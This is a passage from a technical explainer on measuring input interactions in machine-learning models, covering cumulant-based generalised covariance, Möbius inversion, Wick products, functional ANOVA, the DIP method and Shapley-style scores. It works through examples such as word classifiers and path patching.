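We need to order partitions to get a general formula for the term with all the inputs in one block. One partition refines another if each of its blocks lies inside a block of the other. For example, X|Y|Z refines X,Y|Z, and both refine X,Y,Z. Neither X,Y|Z nor X,Z|Y refines the other, so the order is partial. By convention, every partition refines itself.

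MacLeod and colleagues prove that for any partition π, the expectation E_f(π) is the sum of K_f over all the refinements of π. For example,

E_f(X,Y|Z,W) = K_f(X,Y|Z,W) + K_f(X,Y|Z|W) + K_f(X|Y|Z,W) + K_f(X|Y|Z|W).

For the two pairs of words, this is 0.0225 + 0.0375 + 0.0375 + 0.0625 = 0.16. If f is a product, we can check the result by multiplying out E[XY]E[ZW] = (κ(X,Y) + κ(X)κ(Y))(κ(Z,W) + κ(Z)κ(W)). *Cumulants from Möbius inversion* derives the general rule for products this way.

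For other functions, we prove the result by induction on the number of blocks in π. If π has one block, every partition refines it, and the terms add up to the joint expectation by definition. Suppose that π has several blocks and that the result holds for every function and every partition with fewer blocks. Let B be a block of π.

1. Averaging f over the other blocks leaves a function of the inputs in B. The joint expectation of this function is E_f(π), and it splits into one term for each partition β of B.
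2. Each of these terms is a fixed combination of averages over the inputs in B. Since B and the other blocks come from separate examples, we can take the averages in either order. We can therefore calculate K_f(β) first, which leaves a function of the inputs outside B, and average that function over the other blocks afterwards.
3. The other blocks form a partition with fewer blocks than π. By assumption, the average in step 2 is a sum of terms, one for each refinement γ of that smaller partition. By the recursive rule, each of them is K_f(β|γ).

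Choosing β and γ is the same as choosing a refinement of π, which completes the proof.

### Möbius inversion

The theorem gives each expectation as a sum of terms. These sums overlap, so we have to correct for repeated subtractions when we recover a single term from the expectations. With three inputs, subtracting E_f(X,Y|Z), E_f(X,Z|Y) and E_f(Y,Z|X) from the joint expectation removes each pairwise term once but K_f(X|Y|Z) three times. We therefore add back the product expectation, which equals K_f(X|Y|Z), twice, and this gives the coefficient of 2.

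The general method is Möbius inversion, which Gian-Carlo Rota developed for partially ordered sets. It gives each partition a weight so that the weighted sum of the expectations equals K_f of all the inputs together. By the theorem, K_f(α) is a term in E_f(π) whenever α refines π. The one-block partition must therefore have weight 1, and for every other partition α, the weights of all partitions that α refines must add up to zero.

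Those partitions are the ways of merging the blocks of α, so the weight depends only on how many blocks α has. We can work it out step by step:

- A partition with two blocks refines only itself and the one-block partition, so its weight is −1.
- A partition with three blocks also refines three partitions with two blocks, so its weight is −(1 − 3) = 2.
- A partition with four blocks also refines seven partitions with two blocks and six with three, so its weight is −(1 − 7 + 12) = −6.

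The weight for b blocks is w_b = (−1)^(b−1) (b−1)!, where (b−1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to b − 1. These weights always add up to zero over all partitions. If all but one of the b blocks are merged into k groups, the last block can join any of the k groups or stay on its own. These options have a total weight of k·w_k + w_(k+1), which is zero because w_(k+1) = −k·w_k. The same is true for every way of merging the other blocks, so the full total is zero.

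This gives the closed form

K_f(all inputs) = sum over all partitions π of (−1)^(b−1) (b−1)! · E_f(π),

where b is the number of blocks in π. For three inputs the coefficients are 1 for the joint expectation, −1 for each of the three partitions with two blocks and 2 for the product expectation, as before. For a term with several blocks, we apply the formula within each block and multiply the weights. In K_f(X,Y|Z,W), each pair can stay together with weight 1 or split with weight −1, which reproduces its coefficients of 1, −1, −1 and 1.

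MacLeod and colleagues calculate the coefficients recursively and do not give this formula. It is the standard formula for cumulants, with E_f(π) in place of a product of expectations.

### Binary inputs

For two binary inputs, K_f was the product of a contrast and a covariance. A similar result holds for any number of binary inputs. Since x² = x when x is 0 or 1, we can write any function of three such inputs as a polynomial

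f(x,y,z) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃z + c₄xy + c₅xz + c₆yz + c₇xyz.

K_f is linear in f, so we can consider the pieces one at a time. Every piece except the last leaves out at least one input. If a piece leaves out z, it makes no difference which example Z comes from, so its expectations under X,Y,Z and X,Y|Z are the same, and so are those under X,Z|Y, Y,Z|X and X|Y|Z. In the formula for K_f(X,Y,Z), the first two cancel, and the other three have coefficients −1, −1 and 2, so they cancel too. In *Hilbert space embeddings of independence tests and interaction measures of several variables* (Guella, 2024), the corresponding property holds for any number of inputs of any type. Only the last piece survives, so

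K_f(X,Y,Z) = c₇ × κ(X,Y,Z).

The coefficient c₇ is the contrast between x and y when z is 1, minus the same contrast when z is 0. It depends only on the model, and the cumulant depends only on the data. In the XOR data the cumulant is −1/8, which gives the following values:

| Function of three bits | c₇ | K_f(X,Y,Z) on the XOR data |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | −1/8 |
| OR | 1 | −1/8 |
| Majority (1 if at least two inputs are 1) | −2 | +1/4 |
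| Parity (1 if an odd number of inputs are 1) | 4 | −1/2 |

The formula also explains the zero in the three-word example. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves that distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the third cumulant, so the cumulant must be zero, and K_f(X,Y,Z) is zero for every model, including parity. A researcher using a dataset balanced in this way, such as one that is half French and half English, could easily conclude that a model has no three-way interactions when the dataset could not have revealed any.

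### The measures of Lancaster and Streitberg

We can also separate the model from the data when the inputs are not binary. Each expectation in the closed form is a sum of f(x,y,z) times a probability, so we can collect the probabilities:

S(x,y,z) = P(x,y,z) − P(x,y)P(z) − P(x,z)P(y) − P(y,z)P(x) + 2P(x)P(y)P(z)

K_f(X,Y,Z) is then the sum of f(x,y,z)·S(x,y,z) over all combinations of values. S is a signed measure, which is like a probability distribution except that it can be negative, and its values sum to zero. In the XOR data, S is +1/8 for the four combinations with an even number of 1s and −1/8 for the other four. AND outputs 1 only at (1,1,1), so its term is −1/8. For any model with outputs between 0 and 1, the term on these data lies between −1/2 and +1/2, and for parity it is −1/2.

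The statistician H. O. Lancaster proposed a measure of this kind for any number of variables, and in 1990 Streitberg corrected it. Both wanted a measure that is zero whenever the variables split into independent groups. Lancaster wrote his as a formal product, which for four variables is

(P₁* − P₁)(P₂* − P₂)(P₃* − P₃)(P₄* − P₄).

When we multiply this out, the starred symbols in each term merge into the joint distribution of their variables. For example, P₁*P₂*P₃P₄ stands for P₁₂P₃P₄. Every term therefore has at most one block with more than one variable. With two or three variables, no partition has more than one such block, so none is missing and Lancaster's measure equals Streitberg's. With four variables, the partitions into two pairs are missing from the expansion.

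The two pairs of words from unrelated sentences are independent of each other, so the four words have no four-way dependence. But averaging AND against Lancaster's measure gives the fourth central moment, E[(X−½)(Y−½)(Z−½)(W−½)] = 0.15² = 0.0225, which is the value of K_f(X,Y|Z,W). Streitberg's measure includes all fifteen partitions, with the weights from the closed form, and gives 0. Substituting the refinement theorem into Lancaster's formula shows that, for any f, his measure gives the sum of K_f over all partitions in which no input is alone.

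Liu, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions*, show that Lancaster's measure is still informative for four or more variables. It is zero whenever at least one variable is independent of all the others, so a non-zero value means that no variable is independent of the rest. Jansma (2024), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, traces the difference between central moments and cumulants to the choice of parts. Möbius inversion over subsets of the variables gives central moments, while inversion over partitions gives cumulants. Jansma warns that the justification for interactions found by inversion depends on this choice, and that they "are not guaranteed to be 'real' or useful".

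Uniqueness is a strong argument for the partition version. Streitberg proved that, for the term involving all the inputs, the coefficients in the closed form above are the only ones that give the joint distribution a weight of 1, treat all the variables alike and yield zero for every distribution that splits into independent groups. *On symmetric partition lattices and probability interactions* (Guella, 2026) restates the result. MacLeod and colleagues arrived at the same coefficients by imitating the formula for products.

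Streitberg's measure can also be zero when the variables do not split into independent groups. The three-word distribution is one example, and Guella constructs one for every number of variables from three up. In Guella's construction, one binary variable is correlated with each of the others, and all the dependence is pairwise.

For normal distributions, K_f can be non-zero even when the ordinary cumulant is zero. All cumulants of three or more jointly normal variables are zero, so K_f(X,Y,Z) is zero if f is xyz. But Guella proves that Streitberg's measure is zero for a normal distribution only if the variables split into independent groups. If they don't, K_f(X,Y,Z) must be non-zero for some other f. One example is f = x²y²z², where the variables have mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5. The joint expectation is 3.5, each of the three partitions with two blocks gives 1.5,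 and the product expectation is 1, so K_f(X,Y,Z) = 3.5 − 4.5 + 2 = 1.

### What does path patching assume?

In path patching, described in the first section, the researcher keeps the original input on the routes through a network that supposedly matter and gives all the other routes the same replacement input. One measure that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose is the change in the network's average loss, which is its average error against the correct answers. The correct answer is always the one for the original input.

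Here f is the loss as a function of the correct answer and each route's copy of the input. The test compares the joint expectation of f with its expectation under a partition into two blocks, kept and discarded. By the refinement theorem, the second expectation is the sum of K_f over all partitions in which no block contains both a kept and a discarded input. The change in average loss therefore comes entirely from the remaining partitions, which have at least one block containing both. In MacLeod and colleagues' terms, the hypothesis allows interactions among the kept inputs and among the discarded ones, but none between the two groups.

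Suppose we discard only x₃ in the earlier network, whose output is h(g(x₃) + x₂) + g(x₁) + x₀. Of the fifteen partitions, five leave x₃ on its own and ten put it in a block with a kept input. If f is the output itself, nine of those ten terms are zero, because x₃ combines non-additively only with x₂. The test then measures only the term for the partition that groups x₂ with x₃ and leaves x₀ and x₁ on their own. If f is the loss, which is usually a non-linear function of the output, any of the ten terms can contribute, as can further terms that involve the correct answer.

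Passing the test shows only that the mixed terms add up to about zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a network that takes a majority vote among identical components, where keeping any majority of them is enough to preserve the output. Suppose there are three components that each copy the same bit, and the bit is 1 in 20% of examples. Each pairwise term is then 0.096 and the three-way term is −0.192. If we discard the third component, the mixed terms are two of the pairwise terms and the three-way term, which add up to 0.096 + 0.096 − 0.192 = 0. The test therefore measures no change, although every mixed term is non-zero.

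In that example the output is the same in every case, so no other way of comparing outputs would have revealed the interactions. The average loss can also miss real changes when the patched network does better on some examples and worse on others, because the differences cancel out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generally recommend comparing the two networks example by example, but the theorem does not directly cover measures that do this. They also describe a case where the cancellation is useful. For prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, a researcher studying stored facts about animals may want to ignore the network's general preference for common words. If the dataset also contains each prompt with "smaller" in place of "bigger", the effects of that preference cancel in the average.

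The theorem also shows why it matters whether the discarded routes share a replacement. A single shared example keeps all the interactions among them in the comparison, whereas using a separate example for each route puts every discarded input in its own block, so the test also assumes that the discarded routes do not interact. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer a shared example partly because discarded routes may cancel. If one route carries x and another carries approximately −x, their sum is close to zero when both receive the same replacement. With separate replacements, the sum varies from case to case, and later layers may respond to values they would never encounter in normal use.

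## How is an interaction measured at one particular input?

The generalised covariance is an average over a dataset, so it can be zero even for a model that combines its inputs, such as XOR. MacLeod and colleagues instead decompose the output at one particular input (x,y) into generalised Wick terms, one for each subset of the inputs. Each term is the part of the output that comes from the inputs in its subset having their values at (x,y) rather than their usual values in the data.

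### Wick products

These terms generalise the Wick product, which takes its name from the physicist Gian-Carlo Wick. Lukkarinen and Marcozzi (2015) explain in *Wick polynomials and time-evolution of cumulants* that it arose in quantum field theory, where physicists replaced products of field operators with polynomials that removed singular terms from their calculations. The construction also works for ordinary random variables, where three rules define it:

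1. The Wick product of no variables is 1.
2. Every other Wick product has an average of zero.
3. The derivative of a Wick product with respect to one variable is the Wick product of the remaining variables.

By these rules, the Wick product of x alone has derivative 1 and average zero, so it is x − E[X]. For x and y together, the derivative with respect to x must be y − E[Y] and the derivative with respect to y must be x − E[X]. Only xy − E[Y]x − E[X]y plus a constant has both derivatives, and the zero average fixes the constant at 2E[X]E[Y] − E[XY]. The result simplifies to

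(x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) − Cov[X,Y].

This is the product of the two deviations at this input, minus the average of that product over the data. In their post, MacLeod and colleagues describe it as how much "more together" x and y are than we would expect from the covariance.

Wick products and cumulants both come from the moment generating function, E[exp(θX)]. Its logarithm gives the cumulants. Dividing exp(θx) by the moment generating function gives a power series in θ, in which the coefficient of θⁿ/n! is the nth Wick power of x, meaning the Wick product of n copies of x. For a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the Wick powers are the Hermite polynomials, as Ebrahimi-Fard, Patras and colleagues (2020) note in *Wick polynomials in non-commutative probability*. The second and third are x² − 1 and x³ − 3x.

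Lukkarinen and Marcozzi prove a more direct link. Suppose we multiply a Wick product by other variables and expand the average of the result into products of cumulants. The expansion omits every partition that has a block containing only variables from the Wick product. For the Wick product of X and Y multiplied by Z, four of the five partitions have such a block, so the average is κ(X,Y,Z).

### Any function of two inputs

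Rearranging the formula for the Wick product gives an identity for the ordinary product:

xy = E[XY] + E[Y](x − E[X]) + E[X](y − E[Y]) + (the Wick product of x and y)

Each part is a combination of averages of xy in which we hold some inputs at their actual values and draw the others from the data. MacLeod and colleagues put f in place of the product, as they did for covariance. Let E[f(x,Y)] be the average output when we hold x fixed and draw Y from its marginal distribution, and let E[f(X,y)] be the reverse. The output f(x,y) is then the sum of four parts:

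- the joint expectation, E_f(X,Y)
- the single effect of x, which is E[f(x,Y)] − E_f(X|Y)
- the single effect of y, which is E[f(X,y)] − E_f(X|Y)
- the interaction, W_f(x,y) = f(x,y) − E[f(x,Y)] − E[f(X,y)] + 2E_f(X|Y) − E_f(X,Y)

In the two-word example, AND has a joint expectation of 0.40 and a product expectation of 0.25. If x is 1, the output is 1 whenever Y is 1, so E[f(1,Y)] = 0.5. Subtracting the product expectation gives a single effect of 0.25 for x, and the effect of y is the same. At (1,1), the joint expectation and the two single effects add up to 0.90. The output is 1, so the interaction is the remaining 0.10. The table gives the parts for all four functions at (1,1).

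| Function | Output at (1,1) | Joint expectation | Single effect of x | Single effect of y | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| OR | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| XOR | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The interaction is zero at every input if f is additive. For any function of two binary inputs, it equals the contrast times the Wick product of x and y.

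OR is the French classifier, for which resampling either word alone had no effect on the output. Here each word has a single effect of 0.25, because we average over the other word instead of holding it at "French". The interaction is negative because the two French words are redundant, so together they raise the output by less than the sum of their single effects.

The single-word scores can be recovered from the decomposition. The fall in output when we resample x alone is f(x,y) − E[f(X,y)], and substituting the four parts shows that this equals the single effect of x, plus the interaction, plus K_f(X,Y). For OR at (1,1), this is 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0. Both single-word scores include the interaction and the generalised covariance, so they do not add up to the effect of replacing both words.

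### Why the interaction averages to zero

AND has an interaction of 0.10 when the words match and −0.40 when they differ. Matching pairs make up 80% of the data, so the average interaction is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0. The average is zero for every f. If we draw X and Y together and average the formula for W_f, the first term becomes the joint expectation and the next two each become the product expectation, so the terms cancel.

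It may seem odd that the interaction averages to zero when MacLeod and colleagues call the generalised covariance the average interaction. The two statements use different baselines. Consider the quantity

f(x,y) − E[f(x,Y)] − E[f(X,y)] + E_f(X|Y),

which compares the output with what it would be if the single effects simply added up. Its average over the data is K_f(X,Y). The Wick interaction is this quantity minus its average, and the decomposition puts the average into the constant, because the joint expectation is the product expectation plus K_f. An interaction of zero at one input therefore means that x and y combine there to the same extent as they do on average, which may be a lot.

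This also means that if we change the dependence between two inputs but keep both marginal distributions, the interaction W_f rises or falls by the same amount at every input.

The derivative rule for Wick products carries over to smooth functions. The derivative of W_f(x,y) with respect to x is

∂f/∂x at (x,y), minus the average of ∂f/∂x at (x,Y).

The interaction therefore increases with x wherever the output is more sensitive to x at this y than on average. In general, differentiating a term with respect to one of its inputs, x, gives the term of ∂f/∂x for the remaining inputs. MacLeod and colleagues mistakenly keep x among the inputs on the right-hand side of this rule. If f(x) = x, the term for x is x − E[X] and its derivative is 1, but their version of the rule gives 1 − 1 = 0.

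### Three or more inputs

With three inputs there are eight subsets, each with its own term. For each subset, we average f over the inputs outside it, drawing them jointly, and then calculate the subset's term from the resulting function. The term for all three inputs is the output minus the other seven terms. By the same argument as for two inputs, every term except the constant averages to zero when we draw its inputs jointly.

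For AND in the previous section's example of three words from one sentence, the output of 1 at (1,1,1) is the sum of a constant of 0.20, three single effects of 0.15 each, three pairwise interactions of 0.10 each, and a three-way interaction of 0.05. The three-way cumulant term K_f(X,Y,Z) was zero for every model on these data, so the decomposition at a single input recovers a three-way interaction that the average could not show.

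The two decompositions are related by averaging. If we hold z fixed, calculate the interaction of x and y, and average the result over all three inputs drawn together, we get K_f(X,Y,Z), with its five expectations and their coefficients. For two inputs, averaging the ordinary single-input score, f(x,y) − E[f(X,y)], over the data gives K_f(X,Y).

### Independent inputs and functional ANOVA

If the inputs are independent, the joint and product expectations are equal and the interaction simplifies to

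f(x,y) − E[f(x,Y)] − E[f(X,y)] + E[f].

This is the interaction term of functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits a function into a constant, single-input effects and interaction effects. It goes back to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding, who had found the covariance identity eight years earlier. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) restate the general formula in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. The component for a set S of inputs is

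f_S = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · E[f given the inputs in T],

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. This is Möbius inversion again, but over subsets instead of partitions.

In functional ANOVA, a component must average to zero over each of its inputs separately, with the others held fixed. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026), which uses the decomposition to study how uncertain inputs affect a simulation, takes this condition as the definition. The condition is stronger than the one a Wick interaction meets, which is a zero average over all the inputs at once.

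The stronger condition makes different components orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero. Suppose S contains an input that T does not. If we average f_S·f_T over that input first, f_T does not change and f_S averages to zero. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the variances of the components. For AND on two independent fair bits, the two single effects and the interaction are each +0.25 or −0.25, so each has a variance of 0.0625, a third of the total of 0.1875. For XOR on the same bits, where K_f was zero, the interaction is +0.5 or −0.5 at every input.

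Orthogonality matters when we want to leave terms out. MacLeod and colleagues suggest that calling an interaction unimportant should mean that f is still well approximated without it. If the components are orthogonal, dropping the interaction leaves the best additive approximation to f, and the mean squared error is exactly the variance of the dropped term.

### What goes wrong when the inputs are dependent?

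The problem doesn't appear in the two-word example. Given X = 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.8, so the interaction for AND averages 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0. It also averages 0 given X = 0, and given either value of Y. These averages are 0 for any two bits that are each 1 half the time.

Now let P(1,1) = 0.4, P(1,0) = 0.2, P(0,1) = 0.1 and P(0,0) = 0.3. X is 1 in 60% of cases, Y is 1 in 50%, and their covariance is 0.1. The interaction for AND is 0.10 at (1,1) and −0.30 at (1,0). Given X = 1, these values occur with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the interaction averages −1/30. Given X = 0, it averages 1/20. The overall average is still zero, but knowing x alone now helps predict the interaction, so part of it is an effect of x.

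The variances no longer sum to the variance of AND either. The single effects have variances of 0.06 and 0.09 and the interaction has a variance of 0.05, for a total of 0.20, but the variance of AND on these data is 0.24. The two single effects are positively correlated, which adds 0.06, and the interaction is negatively correlated with the effect of x, which subtracts 0.02.

Lukkarinen and Marcozzi note that Wick products of normally distributed variables come from an orthogonalisation procedure, while those of other variables are typically not orthogonal. Even for normal variables, the orthogonality holds between polynomials of different degrees, not between sets of inputs. If X and Y have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, their Wick product is xy − ρ. It is uncorrelated with x and with y, but its average given x is ρ(x² − 1), so it is correlated with x².

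### Functional ANOVA for dependent inputs

When inputs are dependent, we generally cannot make all the components orthogonal to one another, but we can impose a weaker condition. In 2007 Giles Hooker defined a generalised functional ANOVA in which each component must be orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of its inputs. The interaction of x and y must therefore average to zero given x alone and given y alone, but the single effects of x and y may still be correlated. According to Ferrere and colleagues, Charles Stone had used this condition in 1994, Jianhua Huang had made it explicit in 1998, and Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem.

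For two binary inputs, we can solve the problem by hand. If we multiply the interaction at each pair by that pair's probability, each row and column of the products must sum to zero, as with the probability differences behind K_f. The interaction is therefore k/P(x,y) for matching pairs and −k/P(x,y) for mismatched ones, for some number k. Subtracting the interaction from f must leave an additive function, so the interaction must have the same contrast as f, which determines k. For AND in the last example, k is 0.048.

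| x | y | Probability | AND | Wick interaction | Hooker's interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Dropping the Wick interaction gives a mean squared error of 0.05. Dropping Hooker's gives 0.048, the smallest error any additive function can have here. The difference is small in this case but can be much larger. In the original two-word example, the two interactions are identical.

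A more general solution also relies on dividing by the probability. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives this solution for categorical inputs, which have finitely many values. For each set of inputs, the method divides functions with values of −1, 0 and 1 by the probability of those inputs' values. Each component is a weighted sum of the resulting functions, and the weights solve a system of linear equations. The method allows any dependence between the inputs, and gives the classical decomposition if they are independent.

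The solution is unique only if every combination of values has a positive probability. Ferrere and colleagues give an example with two bits that are always equal, so a function of the first bit and the same function of the second give identical outputs on all the data. In their other example, the two bits are never both 1. Any function on the three remaining pairs is additive, so OR equals x + y there and needs no interaction. When there is a choice, their algorithm tries functions of fewer inputs first and adds an interaction only if the simpler functions cannot reproduce it. They regard the ambiguity as a property of the data that affects any such decomposition.

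They also measured how much of the variance in several models' outputs the single effects could reproduce. The single effects reproduced essentially all of the variance for a mushroom classifier, 54% for a neural network's estimate of the probability that an image shows a handwritten 3, and 0.3% for a transformer trained to classify poker hands. The poker result makes sense, because the value of a hand depends on how the cards combine.

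For continuous inputs, mathematicians knew that Hooker's decomposition exists and is unique under suitable conditions, but they had no explicit description of the functions that can serve as a given component until *Generalized Functional ANOVA* gave one. Ferrere and colleagues assume that every input lies in a bounded interval and that the joint density is bounded above and bounded below by a positive number. They take products of Legendre polynomials, each of which integrates to zero over its interval, and divide them by the density of the inputs involved. If we multiply such a function by any function of only some of those inputs and take the average, the density cancels and the integral over a left-out input is zero. The researchers prove that every function with finite variance has a unique and stable expansion in these functions, so we can find the decomposition by estimating the coefficients.

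The lower bound on the density excludes normal distributions, whose density approaches zero in the tails, and inputs that determine one another. Ferrere and colleagues leave open how estimation errors behave. Their proof-of-concept experiments used six datasets with 8 to 81 inputs. Single effects and pairwise interactions reproduced at least 85% of the variance in each model's output.

Path patching is an extreme case of inputs that determine one another, because the routes through the network carry copies of the same input. Any function of the copies can be written as a function of one copy alone, so an additive function reproduces the output exactly and Hooker's interaction is zero. The Wick terms remain informative because they also depend on what the network would output if the copies differed. If two routes carry a bit that equals 1 in 20% of examples and the network computes their AND,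 the Wick interaction is 0.48 when the bit is 1 and −0.12 when it is 0. MacLeod and colleagues propose using the Wick terms to measure how much a combination of routes contributed to a particular output.

### Separating interaction from dependence in predictive power

König and colleagues use the same idea of a pure interaction to explain how well inputs predict an outcome. Their method, DIP (disentangling interactions and dependencies), starts from the best prediction of the outcome from all the inputs. They divide the inputs into two groups and find the function g₁ + g₂ closest to this prediction in mean squared error, where g₁ depends only on the first group and g₂ only on the second. The pure interaction h is the residual, which is the prediction minus g₁ + g₂. They prove that an additive function is the best fit exactly when its residual averages to zero given either group alone, so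 for two inputs h is the same as Hooker's interaction.

Here the predictive power of a group is the variance of the best prediction from that group alone. Subtracting the predictive power of each group from that of both together gives what König and colleagues call the cooperative impact. Their main theorem splits it into

Var(h) − [Var(E[g₂ given group 1]) + Var(E[g₁ given group 2]) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂)].

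Since h is uncorrelated with any function of a single group, the predictive power of both groups is Var(g₁) + Var(g₂) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂) + Var(h). The best prediction from group 1 alone is g₁ plus the average of g₂ given group 1, and h contributes nothing to it. Its variance is Var(g₁) + Var(E[g₂ given group 1]) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂). Subtracting this and the matching expression for group 2 from the predictive power of both groups gives the formula.

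The first term comes only from the interaction, and the bracket only from the additive part of the prediction. The bracket is zero if the groups are independent. Its two variances measure how well each group can substitute for the other, and the covariance shows whether their effects tend to reinforce or offset each other.

For the French classifier in the two-word example, each word alone has a predictive power of 0.16, and both together have 0.24. The cooperative impact is −0.08, made up of +0.04 from the interaction and −0.12 from the dependence. AND gives the same figures. DIP cannot distinguish two words that are redundant from two that are both necessary, because it measures the size of an interaction by its variance, which has no sign. The Wick interaction and the generalised covariance each have opposite signs in the two cases.

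Dependence can also make the cooperative impact positive. In an example from König and colleagues, students gain 4 points in an exam if they did their homework and 2 if they attended a review session. Half the students did the homework and half attended the session, and three quarters did exactly one of the two. Attendance alone has a predictive power of 0, because students who attended had usually skipped their homework and the two effects cancel. Homework alone has a predictive power of 2.25, and the two together have 3. The cooperative impact is therefore 0.75, even though the score is just the sum of the two effects.

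The same thing happened in their analysis of about 6,500 wines. Residual sugar was one of the most important inputs for predicting quality, measured by how much predictive power was lost without it, but most of that importance came from cooperation with other inputs. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each is much more useful when the other is known. Citric acidity was among the best predictors on its own, but it looked irrelevant by the same measure because other inputs, mainly volatile acidity, carried the same information. For house prices in California, the importance of longitude and latitude came mostly from interactions, since it takes both to locate a house.

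### Two cases with the same predictive power

In König and colleagues' example from the first section, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂, where the inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictive-power scores, as shares of the variance, are the same when c = 0 and the inputs' correlation is 0 as when c = √6 and their correlation is 0.5.

DIP separates them. In the first case, neither the interaction nor the dependence contributes anything. In the second, the pure interaction accounts for 26% of the variance, and the dependence subtracts the same amount, with 7 percentage points coming from the inputs substituting for each other and 19 from the covariance of their effects.

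The pure interaction is much smaller than one might expect from the coefficient of √6. The Wick interaction, √6(x₁x₂ − 0.5), has a variance of 7.5, which is 71% of the total variance of 10.5. But because the inputs are correlated, x₁² and x₂² predict much of the product x₁x₂. The best additive fit therefore includes about 0.98x₁² + 0.98x₂², although neither square appears in the formula for the outcome. The residual from this fit has a variance of only 2.7.

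The more useful figure depends on the purpose. König and colleagues want to learn about the data, so they avoid drawing inputs separately, because doing so creates combinations that the data may never contain. They count anything that a single input can predict as an effect of that input. Someone studying a trained network may care more that it multiplies its inputs, and would not want most of that multiplication to appear as two squared terms. The Wick interaction keeps the product intact, but dropping the interaction leaves a poor additive approximation.

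The generalised covariance also differs between the two cases. It equals c times the correlation, or about 1.22 in the second case and 0 in the first. Since both inputs have mean zero, it is also the average outcome, which measures of predictive power ignore. But the generalised covariance would also be 0 if the inputs were independent and c were √6, even though the pure interaction would then account for three quarters of the variance.

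## How do Shapley-style interaction scores relate to these terms?

Machine learning researchers more often measure interactions with scores from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's earnings among its members. Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule in 1953. For a model, the players are the inputs and the earnings are the output at one particular set of input values, so the scores measure much the same thing as the generalised Wick terms. For two inputs, one common version of the pair's score differs from the Wick interaction only by a constant, twice the generalised covariance. With three or more inputs, the relation is more complicated.

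### Value functions and dividends

A team can work with some of its members missing, but a model needs a value for every input. A value function v(S) therefore gives the model's expected output when we know only the inputs in the set S. If we know nothing, it is the joint expectation, and if we know everything, it is the actual output. In between there are two main versions:

- The interventional value function holds the known inputs fixed and draws the rest from the data, regardless of the known values. This amounts to resampling everything outside S from one shared random example.
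- The conditional value function draws the rest only from examples in which the known inputs have their present values.

The names of these versions vary. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls the first version marginal and adds a third that sets the missing inputs to a fixed baseline.

For AND at (1,1) in the two-word example, once we know that x is 1, the output depends on whether Y is 1. The interventional version draws Y from its marginal distribution, which gives 0.5. The conditional version draws Y from sentences whose first word is French, which gives 0.8.

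The dividend m(S) is the part of the value function that belongs to S and to none of its subsets. For a single input it is v(x) − v(∅), and for a pair it is

m(x,y) = v(x,y) − v(x) − v(y) + v(∅).

The dividend of a set S is v(S) minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets, so v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S, including S itself. The same Möbius inversion gives the components of functional ANOVA.

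| AND at (1,1) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| v(x) and v(y) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| v(x,y) | 1 | 1 |
| Dividend of each input | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Dividend of the pair | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The pair's dividend is positive in the interventional version, where one French word does not make the other more likely to be French, so AND needs both. It is negative in the conditional version, where the first French word already makes the second likely to be French, so the two words look partly redundant.

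### The Shapley value

Suppose we reveal the inputs one at a time in a random order and credit each with the change in v when we reveal it. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all orders. The dividend of a set enters the total when we reveal the set's last member, and each member is equally likely to be last. The Shapley value therefore shares each dividend equally among the members of its set:

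Shapley value of input i = the sum of m(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i.

For AND, this gives 0.1 + 0.4/2 = 0.3 in the interventional version and 0.4 − 0.2/2 = 0.3 in the conditional one. The versions must agree here because Shapley values always add up to the output minus its mean, which is 0.6, and the two words play identical roles. At (1,0) the roles differ, and the Shapley value of x is 0.05 in the interventional version and 0.2 in the conditional one. But even then we cannot tell from the Shapley values whether the interaction is positive or negative.

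Other attribution scores allocate the same dividends differently. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises a study room by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. When all three objects are present, the Shapley value of the book is 3 + 2/3. Occlusion, which removes one input and measures the change in the output, gives the book 3 + 2. It also gives the desk and the lamp 2 each, so it counts the interaction three times.

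Resampling a single input works like occlusion, but with a random replacement instead of a fixed one. When we resample x alone, the output falls by the sum of all interventional dividends that include x. For OR at (1,1), these dividends are 0.4 for x and −0.4 for the pair, so they cancel.

Fumagalli and colleagues call an input's own dividend its pure effect, the Shapley value its partial effect, and the sum of the dividends of all sets that include it its full effect. They computed all three for a sentiment model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. Its positive contribution came from its combinations with other words, mainly "bad" and "enjoyable".

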